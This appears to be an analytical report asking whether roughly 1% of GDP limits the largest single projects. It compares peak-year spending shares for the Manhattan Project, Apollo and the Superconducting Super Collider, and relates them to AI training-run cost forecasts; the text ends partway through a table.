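# Share of national income as a ceiling on the largest single projects

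## What it means to measure a project against national income

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is a common yardstick for comparing very large projects from different periods. Dividing a project's cost by GDP shows roughly how much of the economy the project took up. A popular rule of thumb based on such comparisons is that the largest single projects in history have stopped at about 1% of a nation's annual income. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which put American astronauts on the Moon. The comparison should also include the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the United States began and then abandoned, and ITER, a fusion reactor that a group of countries is building in France. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the rule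 by taking 1% of GDP as the most that anyone would spend on training one AI model.

### A record or a ceiling

The rule can mean only that no single project has yet passed a certain share of GDP. A stronger version, and the only one that describes a ceiling, is that something prevents single projects from passing that share, so the next one won't pass it either.

The difference matters a lot for prediction. A record is the largest value in a sample, and records get broken. If four past projects were random draws from one distribution, a fifth draw would have a one-in-five chance of beating them all, and nobody could say much about the margin. But these projects are not random draws, because people remember them for being huge. The next ordinary project is therefore unlikely to beat them, though the next extraordinary one might. A forecaster who accepts only the weak form can say that spending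 above the record would be unprecedented. That is a reason to doubt any projection that goes so high, but not a reason to cut the projection off at 1%.

The strong form does justify a cut-off, but it needs more evidence. Its defenders have to identify what keeps projects below the limit and show that it has done so, for instance in projects that governments trimmed or cancelled as the bill approached the limit. If a project stayed under 1% because it had all the money it needed, its share shows only what the job cost, and the country might have paid more.

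Writers can easily go from reporting the share of national income that a past project took to treating that share as a ceiling. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long the largest AI experiments could keep growing before they became unaffordable. Carey wrote that the United States had spent 1% of annual GDP on the Manhattan Project, and in the next sentence supposed that the government could spend "at most 1% of GDP", or $200 billion, on one AI experiment. That supposition is plausible as a rough guess about budgets, but nothing in the argument rules out a project at 2%.

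### GDP, outlays and projects

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* gives the official American definition of GDP as the value of the goods and services that private industry and government produce, minus the value of those used up in production. Without the subtraction, the steel in a rocket would be counted twice, once when the mill sold it and again in the price of the rocket. Some of a project's spending may go to imports or land, which GDP excludes, so a project's "share of GDP" is a ratio that conveys its scale rather than a strict portion of the total.

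Government projects can also be measured against federal outlays, which are all the money the US government pays out in a fiscal year, now October 1 to September 30. Outlays were about $7 trillion in 2025, based on figures in the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026). They differ from budget authority, which is the legal power to enter into commitments that lead to payments later. Congress votes on budget authority, and for most major construction projects the authority available at the start covers the whole estimated cost, although the payments are spread over years. Treating budget authority as spending could therefore put a decade of construction costs in the first year and create a large false peak.

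A project's share of GDP measures its weight on the whole economy, while its share of federal outlays is closer to a measure of its priority within the government. The two shares can differ widely. In the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, both the Manhattan Project and Apollo peak at 0.4% of GDP, but the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal outlays and Apollo took 2.2%, because federal spending was much larger relative to the economy during the Manhattan Project.

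The share also depends on the numerator. A project's peak-year share is its spending in its most expensive year divided by that year's GDP. Its cumulative share is its total cost over all years divided by a single year's GDP. Both are percentages of GDP, and writers often give one without saying which.

The word "project" also needs a definition. *Defining Measures of Worth*, Williamson and Cain's essay on comparing sums of money across time, uses it for any expenditure that covers multiple commodities, including a church, a war and Medicare. No 1% rule could hold under a definition that broad, since US defense spending alone was 15% of GDP in 1952, according to a passage that Carey quotes. The rule is plausible only if a project means spending under one authority towards one defined goal. Apollo fits this definition, but NASA's whole budget does not, and neither does a railway boom, in which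 many companies invest without a common plan. The narrower definition carries some risk of circularity, because a defender of the rule can always save it by splitting a very large effort into several smaller projects.

### Why inflation adjustment is not enough

The familiar way to compare an old cost with a new one is to adjust for inflation. That works well for a loaf of bread, but it makes old projects look smaller than they were, because prices are only part of what has grown. The economy also produces far more than it used to. Two formulas show where the difference comes from:

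Inflation-adjusted cost = old cost × growth in prices

Cost at the same share of GDP = old cost × growth in prices × growth in real output

A project's cost scaled to the same share of national income exceeds its inflation-adjusted cost by a factor equal to the growth in real output, provided that the price index covers the whole economy. The Empire State Building cost $41 million in 1931. The MeasuringWorth website's guide *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* puts that at $491 million in 2009 dollars after adjustment for inflation, which seems low for one of the giant buildings of its day. A building that took the same share of the 2009 economy would have cost $7.6 billion. That is about fifteen times as much, which is roughly how much American output had grown in between. Officer and Williamson's *Explaining the Measures of Worth* describes the share as a measure of opportunity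 cost, meaning what society as a whole gave up, out of everything it produced, to have the building.

For more recent projects the gap is smaller but still large. *Project Apollo 1960*, Dreier's spreadsheet of spending on the Moon landings, converts Apollo's $25.8 billion into $298 billion by inflation and $655 billion by share of GDP. The first figure is in 2024 dollars, but the second is based on the 2020 economy, according to the notes, so using the same year for both would widen the gap. The larger figure is what the country would have to spend now for a program to take up the same share of its economy. Dreier called it "a statement of economic priority" in a passage in CBS News' *Apollo 11*.

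Popular lists of large projects often adjust costs by more than one method. *The Scale of Large Projects* (Olson, 2018) lists the American transcontinental railroad and the Manhattan Project at $30 billion each, but it scales costs from before 1900 by GDP per person and later costs by inflation alone. Only the railroad's figure therefore includes real growth in average incomes since the project was built, so the match between the two figures means very little.

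Share of GDP also has a weakness, because 1% is harder to give up in a country where most output goes on food and shelter than in a rich one. Williamson and Cain argue that no single measure is right for every purpose, and they show that the choice of measure can change a comparison between 1800 and today by a factor of up to 2,000. Share of GDP is the natural choice for measuring how much of its economy a country will commit to one goal.

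### An invented project

Suppose a country with a GDP of $1 trillion spends $2 billion a year on a project for ten years. The cumulative share is 2%, which is the $20 billion total divided by one year's GDP, while the share in any one year is 0.2%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who had heard of the 1% rule would conclude from the first that the project had broken it and from the second that the project had stayed well below the limit.

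Spending on real projects is rarely even. It usually starts small, rises as construction gets going and then tails off. Suppose the same country spends, in billions of dollars, 0.5, 1, 2, 3.5, 5, 3.5, 2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 in successive years. The total is still $20 billion and the cumulative share is still 2%, but the fifth year now takes 0.5% of GDP, two and a half times the average. If GDP stays constant, the peak-year share is the cumulative share multiplied by the fraction of the money spent in the peak year, here a quarter. A government in a hurry could also fit the whole project into two years.

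| How the $20 billion goes out | Spending in the peak year | Peak-year share | Average annual share | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | $2 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Over ten years, with a peak | $5 billion | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Evenly over two years | $10 billion | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The cumulative share is the same in every row, but while it is running, the two-year version takes five times as large a share of annual national income as the version spread evenly over ten years.

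Economic growth also makes the cumulative share depend on which year's GDP is used. If GDP rises by 7% a year in current dollars, it reaches about $1.84 trillion by the tenth year. The cumulative share is then 2% using the first year's GDP but only 1.1% using the last year's, and neither year is obviously the right choice. The peak-year share avoids this problem because it compares spending and GDP from the same year. For the project with a peak, it is 0.38%.

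### Choices that move the result

Some estimates confuse a project's total cost with its peak annual cost. Carey put the Manhattan Project's peak at around 1% of GDP, but the passage quoted in support gives a cumulative share, dividing a three-year cost of $2 billion by the GDP of 1945 alone. The Congressional Research Service's figure for the peak year is less than half as large.

Another choice is whether to count the program or the agency that ran it. In fiscal year 1966, according to the Congressional Research Service, $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion went to Apollo. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses the whole agency's share of GDP, 0.8%, which is double the figure for Apollo alone. Carey also used the whole agency but arrived at about 0.5%, probably because the "NASA Total" in the table Carey relied on covers only the research and development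 account. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) warns that this total leaves out facilities and administration. Apollo's total cost also depends on what is included. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives direct costs of $20.6 billion, which rise to $25.8 billion with overhead and ground facilities and to $28 billion with the related robotic and Gemini missions. NASA as a whole spent $49.4 billion over the same years.

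An international project's share of GDP depends on whose GDP is used. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) contrasts ITER, whose cost several countries share, with single-country efforts. A shared project might cost $10 billion in its peak year, with $4 billion of that paid by a host whose GDP is $2 trillion. If the partners' combined GDP is $40 trillion, the project takes 0.025% of it, while the host's payment is 0.2% of the host's own GDP. Dividing the whole cost by the host's GDP gives 0.5%, which overstates the host's spending because it includes the other partners' payments.

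The widest gap can be between planned and actual cost. The Congressional Research Service gives the original estimate for the Manhattan Project as about $148 million and the eventual cost as $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much, over a somewhat longer period. This matters for a ceiling because actual cost measures what a country ended up paying, while the people who approved the project at the start had agreed to far less. For a cancelled project, the planned share may be far more than the country ever paid.

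In the rest of this report, the main figure for each project is its peak-year share of the paying country's GDP, with the share of government outlays beside it. This figure counts actual spending on the project itself, not on the surrounding agency, and where several countries pay, each country's contribution is divided by its own GDP. The report uses the peak because a limit on what a country can or will pay should appear in the most expensive year. This measure ignores duration, so a program that takes 0.3% of GDP for twenty years looks smaller than one that takes 0.4% for two. Planned costs and cumulative shares are still useful if they are labeled as such.

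### What an AI training run costs

The cost of an AI project also depends on what is counted. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and it uses thousands of chips, often for months. The final training run produces the released model, and its cost excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final runs. The cluster cost is the full price of the data center and chips used for training, while the amortized cost includes only the share of the equipment's useful life that a run takes up. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put the amortized cost of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from March 2023,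 at $40 million including energy, against $800 million to buy the hardware. The cluster cost is closer to a project's peak-year spending, because someone has to pay it up front. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the hardware for the largest single AI supercomputer will cost about $200 billion by 2030. A three-month run on that machine would have an amortized hardware cost of roughly $16 billion, since chips lose about 8% of their value in three months at the depreciation rate Cottier, Rahman and colleagues assume.

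## Budget records of the Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo in 2009, when some policymakers wanted a similarly concentrated effort on energy. It put the Manhattan Project's cost at $2.2 billion over five fiscal years ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) and Apollo's at $19.4 billion over fourteen ($98 billion). Apollo cost more than four times as much after inflation, yet annual spending on each project peaked at 0.4% of GDP. Federal research on energy technology had cost more than either, at $118 billion over 35 years, but peaked at only 0.1% of GDP.

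Rebuilding the two spending curves from annual accounts mostly confirms the 0.4% figure. It also shows that the Congressional Research Service named the wrong peak year for the Manhattan Project and left out part of Apollo's cost. The GDP and outlay figures below are rounded from the Office of Management and Budget's historical tables, which the Congressional Research Service also used. They are for fiscal years, which then ran from July 1 to June 30, so fiscal year 1945 began in July 1944.

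### The Manhattan Project, year by year

Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World*, the official history, lists the project's spending for every month from August 1942 to December 1946. Stan Norris, a biographer of the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, copied the list into a comment under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Adding up the months by fiscal year gives these totals:

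| Fiscal year | Manhattan Project spending | GDP | Federal outlays | Share of GDP | Share of outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | $77 million | $180 billion | $79 billion | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 1944 | $730 million | $209 billion | $91 billion | 0.35% | 0.8% |
| 1945 | $857 million | $221 billion | $93 billion | 0.39% | 0.9% |
| 1946 | $356 million | $223 billion | $55 billion | 0.16% | 0.6% |

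Another $171 million followed in the second half of 1946, before the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over, bringing the total to $2.19 billion.

The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, with funding at 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal outlays. Those percentages rule out 1946, because together they imply that federal outlays were about 40% of GDP. Outlays were near that level in 1944 and 1945, but fell to a quarter of GDP in fiscal year 1946, with the war over.

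Fiscal year 1945 fits much better, at 0.39% of GDP and 0.9% of outlays. Dividing the $939 million the project spent in calendar year 1944 by outlays and GDP for fiscal year 1944 comes even closer. It gives 1.0% of outlays and just under 0.45% of GDP, which round to the published numbers. The Congressional Research Service may have done this and written "1946" by mistake. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* also names 1944 as the year of highest spending. The choice of year hardly affects the result, because the most expensive twelve months on record, April 1944 to March 1945, cost $946 million, still only about 0.4% of GDP.

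The often-repeated figure of nearly 1% for the Manhattan Project, which Carey took from Allen and Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), is the project's total spending as a share of one year's GDP. Spending averaged about 0.3% of GDP a year over the three years from 1943 to 1945.

Apollo's cumulative share is much larger than the Manhattan Project's. Its full cost of $25.8 billion equaled about 2% of GDP in 1973, its last year, or 3.4% of GDP in 1966. Both projects had peak-year shares of around 0.4%, but their cumulative shares were about 1% for the Manhattan Project and at least 2% for Apollo. The 1% that forecasters later adopted therefore doesn't describe both projects on either measure.

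### What the wartime money bought

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) attributes 73% of the $1.89 billion spent through 1945 to plant and 27% to operations. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where three plants enriched uranium by different methods, took 63% of the total. Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium, took 21%, and the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, took 4%.

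A project that builds factories usually spends the most during construction, and the Manhattan Project's spending fits that pattern. Construction work at Oak Ridge and Hanford peaked in early 1944, and the project's total workforce peaked in June at about 125,000, according to Wellerstein. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. By June 1945, the month before the first bomb test, it had fallen by half, to $55 million. A shortage of money could also have reduced spending, but it would probably have left the main plants unfinished, and by June 1945 they were supplying material for the bombs.

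The project also paid for several solutions to the same problem at once, building plants for both uranium and plutonium because nobody knew which would work well enough. It spent another $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite failed as the moderator in the Hanford reactors. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, spending had reached $100 million a month in mid-1944, when one enrichment plant at Oak Ridge kept breaking down, another still lacked a usable filter, and the Hanford reactors were short of fuel. Groves kept all of these routes going, whereas a manager on a tight budget would probably have dropped one to save another. His decision suggests that the project was limited more by time than by money.

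Workers and materials were scarce too. In an average month a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left, mostly by resigning. The *Manhattan District History*, the project's internal account, devotes a whole volume to the official priorities the project needed to get materials and equipment. In a rationed war economy, a larger appropriation could not by itself produce more steel or electricians. If anything limited the project's size, it was more likely such a shortage than a refusal to pay.

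### Approval in secret

President Franklin Roosevelt gave the Manhattan Project tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The original estimate of about $148 million covered only 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service, and actual spending in those three years was $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much. If the estimate had been right, the project would have used less than 0.03% of GDP a year. The early approvals are therefore weak evidence of whether Roosevelt would have agreed in advance to spend 0.4% of GDP.

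Congress had even less chance to object. The Secretary of War discouraged members from asking about the project or visiting its sites. The Congressional Research Service cites Groves and other experts as saying that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" while they "remained completely in the dark". By the end of that month the project had spent $491 million, less than a quarter of its eventual cost.

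The Manhattan Project's secrecy makes it poor evidence for a political ceiling, since a legislature can't reject a cost it doesn't know about. The project is also weak evidence that a country will openly accept such a cost, because only a small group knew what the money was for, and they funded it during a war that took more than 40% of GDP through the federal budget.

Monthly spending was still $59 million in October 1945, after the war ended, but it fell to $24 million in November and about $18 million in the first half of 1946. The United States later spent much more on nuclear weapons. Carey estimates this spending at 4.5% of GDP "for several years", but that figure is probably too high. It multiplies the weapons' average share of defense spending from 1947 to 1952, which was 30%, by defense's share of GDP in 1952, which was 15%. Before the Korean War, defense took only around 5% of GDP,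 and 30% of that is about 1.5%. Even this lower figure is several times the Manhattan Project's peak. Nuclear weapons as a whole were an industry with many goals, so this spending doesn't contradict a ceiling on single projects, but it does show that the country was willing to spend more than 0.4% of GDP on the technology.

### Apollo, year by year

Apollo's accounts are more public but harder to interpret. The $19.4 billion total comes from a NASA table that Dreier advises against using. The table leaves out ground facilities and staff, and it shows no spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal year 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. The version in Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* lists $160 million for fiscal year 1962, including $108 million for flight tests. Dreier concluded that the tests were only proposed in an early budget request and that NASA probably never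 spent the money on them under Apollo.

NASA also published a higher total of $25.4 billion. In the Congressional Research Service's comparison, Stine (2009) suggested that the totals differed probably because analysts disagreed about which missions to count, such as the Skylab space station and the 1975 joint flight with the Soviet Union. Dreier's reconstruction supports a simpler explanation, that only the higher total includes overhead and ground facilities. His own total, which includes both, is $25.8 billion, within 2% of NASA's higher figure.

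The table below uses that fuller reconstruction, which Apollo11Space's *How Much Did The Apollo Program Cost?* reproduces year by year:

| Fiscal year | Apollo spending | GDP | Federal outlays | Share of GDP | Share of outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $0.06 billion | $520 billion | $92 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1961 | $0.30 billion | $530 billion | $98 billion | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1962 | $0.88 billion | $570 billion | $107 billion | 0.15% | 0.8% |
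| 1963 | $2.00 billion | $600 billion | $111 billion | 0.33% | 1.8% |
| 1964 | $3.17 billion | $640 billion | $119 billion | 0.50% | 2.7% |
| 1965 | $3.20 billion | $685 billion | $118 billion | 0.47% | 2.7% |
| 1966 | $3.33 billion | $755 billion | $135 billion | 0.44% | 2.5% |
| 1967 | $3.38 billion | $810 billion | $157 billion | 0.42% | 2.1% |
| 1968 | $3.01 billion | $870 billion | $178 billion | 0.35% | 1.7% |
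| 1969 | $2.45 billion | $950 billion | $184 billion | 0.26% | 1.3% |
| 1970 | $1.93 billion | $1,010 billion | $196 billion | 0.19% | 1.0% |
| 1971 | $1.11 billion | $1,080 billion | $210 billion | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| 1972 | $0.78 billion | $1,180 billion | $231 billion | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| 1973 | $0.18 billion | $1,310 billion | $246 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Apollo's spending in dollars peaked in fiscal year 1967, when it took 0.42% of GDP. This is the peak-year share as defined earlier, and it agrees with the Congressional Research Service's figure of 0.4%, although that figure is based on a narrower cost and the year 1966. Apollo's share of GDP had already peaked in fiscal year 1964, at 0.50%. Spending rose only slightly over the next three years while GDP in current dollars grew by more than a quarter, so the share fell.

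The 0.50% probably slightly overstates Apollo's peak share. Apollo's annual figures are obligations, meaning the value of contracts NASA signed during the year, whereas the Manhattan Project's are expenditures. Contractors often receive their money a year or more after signing. The 1964 figure includes $638 million for building facilities, and some of that must have been paid later, so Apollo's payments probably peaked somewhat after 1964. A range of 0.4% to 0.5% fairly describes the record.

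Spending on the two projects peaked at matching shares of GDP, but Apollo's was spread over more years. The Manhattan Project spent 43% of its total in calendar year 1944, while Apollo spent only 13% of its total in its most expensive year. Apollo stayed above 0.3% of GDP for six fiscal years in a row, compared with two for the Manhattan Project. If a limit on spending depends on how long a country has to keep paying, Apollo was a much larger commitment.

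### Apollo's share and NASA's share

Higher figures for Apollo, usually between 0.5% and 0.8% of GDP, count the whole of NASA. The agency also ran science missions, satellites and aeronautics research. About three of every five dollars it spent between 1960 and 1973 went to Apollo and the programs that directly supported it, according to The Planetary Society. These are the main ways of arriving at a share for 1966:

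| What the figure counts | Spending | GDP used | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's research and development account | $2.97 billion | $755 billion (fiscal year) | 0.39% |
| Apollo with facilities and overhead | $3.33 billion | $755 billion (fiscal year) | 0.44% |
| NASA's research and development account | $4.5 billion | $815 billion (calendar year) | 0.55% |
| All of NASA | $5.9 billion | $755 billion (fiscal year) | 0.8% |

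*Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* gives the smallest amount, which the Congressional Research Service rounds to $3.0 billion. Carey's figure of about 0.5% comes from the third row, which divides an incomplete NASA total by the larger calendar-year GDP. The last row uses a CBS News statement that NASA accounted for roughly 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966. That share of $135 billion in outlays is $5.9 billion, which explains the 0.8% that Berg and Ho used.

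Comparisons with the federal budget vary for a similar reason. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives NASA's 1965 budget as $5.2 billion, or 5.3% of the federal total. As a share of the $118 billion in federal outlays, it would be 4.4%. The higher percentage is probably based on the older "administrative budget", which excluded trust funds such as Social Security and so made every other program's share larger.

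NASA's entire budget is a reasonable measure of how much a country will spend on space. As a measure of the largest single projects, it roughly doubles the figure for Apollo but doesn't affect the one for the Manhattan Project, which had no comparable agency around it. Using cumulative cost for the Manhattan Project (nearly 1%) and NASA's budget for Apollo (0.8%) makes both projects appear to stop just below the same limit, but this similarity disappears when both shares are calculated the same way.

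### Apollo's approval

Unlike the Manhattan Project, Apollo began with a public warning about its price. NASA's request to Congress for fiscal year 1962 initially included only $29.5 million for Apollo. In March 1961 the agency tried to raise this to $72.1 million, but the Bureau of the Budget approved just the original amount, according to a funding appendix on Apollo Explorer. In April the Soviet Union put the first human in space, and in May President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing, warning that it would "carry very heavy costs" (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). Congress then appropriated $160 million, more than five times the original request. Total spending on the lunar effort, including rockets already under development, rose tenfold between fiscal years 1961 and 1964.

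Congress also knew roughly what Apollo would cost. NASA administrator James Webb had estimated $20 billion, including a safety margin on top of the engineers' numbers that he called an "Administrator's Discount". By NASA's count, the program eventually cost $25.4 billion, about a quarter more. Spread evenly over fiscal years 1962 to 1970, Webb's estimate would have been about $2.2 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP in 1961. Apollo is therefore the better evidence of what an elected government will knowingly pay in peacetime. But nobody asked the government for 1%, so Apollo shows only that it accepted about 0.4%.

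Kennedy worried about Apollo's cost. In a private meeting with Webb in 1962, he talked of "fantastic expenditures which wreck our budget", according to BBC News' *Apollo in 50 numbers* (2019), and gave beating the Soviet Union as the reason for paying them. This is the clearest sign in either project's history that a leader felt the cost was close to a limit. Apollo was then taking between 0.15% and 0.33% of GDP, well below its later peak, and Kennedy was alarmed by its effect on the federal budget rather than on the economy. Spending kept growing anyway, and in fiscal year 1964 it was over 50% higher than the year before.

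### Why Apollo's spending fell before the landing

Apollo's inflation-adjusted spending peaked in 1966, three years before Apollo 11 reached the Moon in July 1969. In fiscal year 1969, which ended three weeks before the landing, spending was 27% below its peak even in current dollars. At first sight, the decline suggests that the project had hit a ceiling and that Congress was losing patience before the goal was in reach.

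Most of the fall in spending seems to have come from work being complete. Construction of facilities dropped from $638 million in fiscal year 1964 to $29 million in 1966, by which time NASA had the launch sites and test stands it needed. Spending on Saturn rockets peaked at $1.54 billion in 1966 and fell to $578 million by 1969. Spacecraft spending peaked a year later than rocket spending. Meanwhile, spending on development, support and operations, the smallest of the three direct costs, rose from $197 million in 1966 to $546 million in 1968. The Planetary Society points out that spending on space projects normally peaks before they fly, and concludes that Apollo "had the money it needed when it needed it".

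Congress cut NASA's requests in these years but largely protected the Moon landing. For fiscal year 1968, NASA asked for $2,547 million for Apollo and Congress appropriated $2,496 million, a cut of 2%. Apollo Applications, a plan to use the same hardware for later missions, got $316 million of the $455 million requested, a cut of about 30%.

A limit was arguably still at work. Federal outlays grew by half between fiscal years 1965 and 1968, as the Vietnam War and new social programs expanded, and Apollo's share of them fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The Planetary Society itself calls the spending of the mid-1960s unsustainable. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, but its later budget statement that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" omits the cancellations.

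A fixed ceiling on the share of GDP would not explain the cancellation of the later Apollo landings. Apollo took 0.19% of GDP in fiscal year 1970, less than half the share Congress had accepted six years earlier, and the economy had grown since then. The value of another landing had fallen because the United States had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon.

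## Budget records of the Superconducting Super Collider and ITER

Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, with about a fifth of the machine built and no experiment run. The collider is a better test of a ceiling than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, which both got the money they needed. Congress ended Apollo only after the program had met its main goal. A government that trims a project, delays it and finally cancels it over its cost has reached some kind of limit, and the project's share of GDP at that point helps to show what kind.

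The Super Collider was designed to study the basic structure of matter. About 10,000 superconducting magnets in a 54-mile ring of tunnel south of Dallas would have steered two beams of protons into each other at close to the speed of light, so that physicists could look for unknown particles in the debris. ITER, under construction in southern France, is meant to show that nuclear fusion can produce useful amounts of energy. Its target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. The Super Collider was an American project whose backers hoped for foreign money, while seven members share the cost of ITER under an international agreement.

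### The Super Collider's rising estimates

In 1987 the US Department of Energy told Congress that the Super Collider would cost $5.3 billion and open in 1996. That figure counted each year's spending at that year's prices, and was equivalent to $4.4 billion in 1988 dollars. The department considered its estimate accurate to within 10%. Webre (1988) gave reasons to doubt this in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office. Of the four accelerators the department had built in the 1980s, two stayed on or near budget, but the other two exceeded theirs by 64% and 122% after adjusting for inflation. If the Super Collider overran by the average of the four, 46%, it would cost $6.4 billion in 1988 dollars.

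The official cost estimate for the Superconducting Super Collider rose from $5.9 billion to $8.25 billion in 1990, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *SSC Chronology*. The Department of Energy confirmed the higher figure in January 1991, with completion delayed to 1999. Its independent cost team had meanwhile estimated the total at about $12 billion, almost 45% more.

By mid-1993 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, was certain that the collider would cost more than $11 billion. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, traced the increase to two sources. The Department of Energy had left about $1.2 billion out of its 1991 estimate because it expected other sources to cover it, such as its own physics program, Texas or foreign contributors. A new plan that delayed completion by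 three years added at least another $1.6 billion. These two amounts explain the whole rise from $8.25 billion to $11 billion, so the higher figure doesn't yet include any overrun on the construction itself.

The Super Collider's contractor had identified possible cost increases of $2 billion, of which officials thought $600 million likely. By August 1992, work by the main construction subcontractor had cost 51% more than planned. The project still lacked the reliable cost-tracking system its contract required, so nobody could say with confidence what the final bill would be. The Christian Science Monitor gave a range of $11 billion to $15 billion.

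### The Super Collider's share of GDP

Federal funding for the Super Collider doubled in fiscal year 1992 and then nearly levelled off. The table compares this funding with GDP and federal outlays, which are rounded from the same historical tables as the Apollo figures. The 1991 and 1992 funding amounts are calculated from the increases and shortfalls that the Congressional Budget Office and GAO reported.

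| Fiscal year | Federal funding | GDP | Share of GDP | Share of outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $243 million | $6.1 trillion | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| 1992 | $485 million | $6.4 trillion | 0.008% | 0.04% |
| 1993 | $517 million | $6.8 trillion | 0.008% | 0.04% |
| 1994 (to shut the project down) | $640 million | $7.2 trillion | 0.009% | 0.04% |

The Super Collider's share of GDP peaked at about 0.008% during construction. Apollo's peak-year share was more than fifty times as large. Texas also contributed to the Super Collider, but even if the state had paid its entire $279 million in 1993, the share would have stayed below 0.012%.

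The 1991 plan would have given the project roughly twice the share of GDP that it actually reached. In *Large Nondefense R&D Projects in the Budget*, Moore and Webre (1991) projected that the three largest civilian research projects would receive $5.4 billion in fiscal year 1995. The space station would take $2.6 billion and a system of Earth-observing satellites $1.7 billion, leaving $1.1 billion for the Super Collider, including the foreign payments the department hoped for. Adding the Texas money makes the total about $1.2 billion, or 0.016% of GDP. The Secretary of Energy said the project also needed $1.2 billion in fiscal year 1994 to make up for earlier shortfalls and stay close to schedule.

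In January 1993 the Secretary also recommended that Congress appropriate the entire remaining federal cost, $5.5 billion, in a single year. Even counted as one year's spending, that budget authority would have been less than 0.08% of GDP. The total project cost of $11 billion would have been about 0.16% of 1993 GDP.

### How a small shortfall became a reason to cancel

Congress regularly gave the Super Collider less than the Department of Energy requested. For fiscal year 1993 the department requested $650 million and received $517 million. The project director expected this $133 million shortfall to add $200 million to the total cost unless Congress restored the money the next year, according to GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993). Delays raise costs because a large laboratory has to pay its staff and overhead even when construction is slow, and prices rise in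 the meantime. The department estimated that a full year's delay would cost about $400 million.

The laboratory calculated the effects of a congressional cap on its federal funding. At $650 million a year, the machine would open 18 months late and cost $570 million more. At $550 million a year, it would never open, because overhead and inflation would consume most of the money after fiscal year 2000. The two caps differed by $100 million a year, or about 0.0015% of GDP. A department official objected that managers could have redesigned the work to suit a smaller budget, but agreed that the project could not be finished below some level of funding.

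The Clinton administration's April 1993 budget was very close to the lower figure. The administration requested $640 million for fiscal year 1994 but projected only $551 million for 1995, rising to $591 million in 1997. The department expected this slower schedule to add about $2 billion to the total. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule*, warned that the project might never be completed if funding stayed at that level. Limiting annual spending was raising the total cost, which gave opponents a better argument for ending the project.

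The House of Representatives first voted to end the Super Collider in June 1992, by 232 to 181, but the Senate kept it. In June 1993 the House voted against it again, by 280 to 150. The Senate supported it again in September, by 57 to 42, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed to keep it. On October 19 the House rejected that compromise by 282 to 143, and the Senate agreed to end the project. Congress then appropriated $640 million to close it, the amount the administration had requested to continue building it and more than Congress had provided in any year of construction.

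About $2 billion had gone into the Super Collider by then, according to GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994). The federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $279 million, although Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* gives $400 million for Texas. The assets included about 15 miles of tunnels and shafts. GAO attributes the decision to escalating costs, continuing reports of bad management and concern about the federal deficit. *Looking Back*, an assessment that the American Institute of Physics published a week after the 1993 vote, also begins with the rising price.

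### A limit within the science budget

The Super Collider's cost was an obstacle, but 0.008% of GDP, or even the planned 0.016%, seems too small to strain a national economy. The project was much larger relative to federal science spending. Webre calculated in 1988 that construction would cost about $600 million a year for five years, equal to 7% of all federal spending on basic research and 13% of federal spending on basic research in the physical sciences. It would also more than double high-energy physics' share of the science budget, in a field with about 3% of the country's active basic researchers.

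Moore and Webre examined this pressure across the government in a 1991 study for the Congressional Budget Office. They listed 80 large civilian research projects and facilities, ranging from telescopes and supercomputers to the space shuttle, which they counted only while it was in development. Most of the projects had cost at least $25 million in 1984 dollars. They compared spending on these projects with several budget totals, including domestic discretionary spending, which is the money Congress sets each year for purposes other than defense and foreign affairs. The three largest projects under the administration's plan were the space station, the Earth-observing satellites and the Super Collider.

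| Measure | 1990 | 1996, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest projects, share of nondefense research spending | 8% | 15% |
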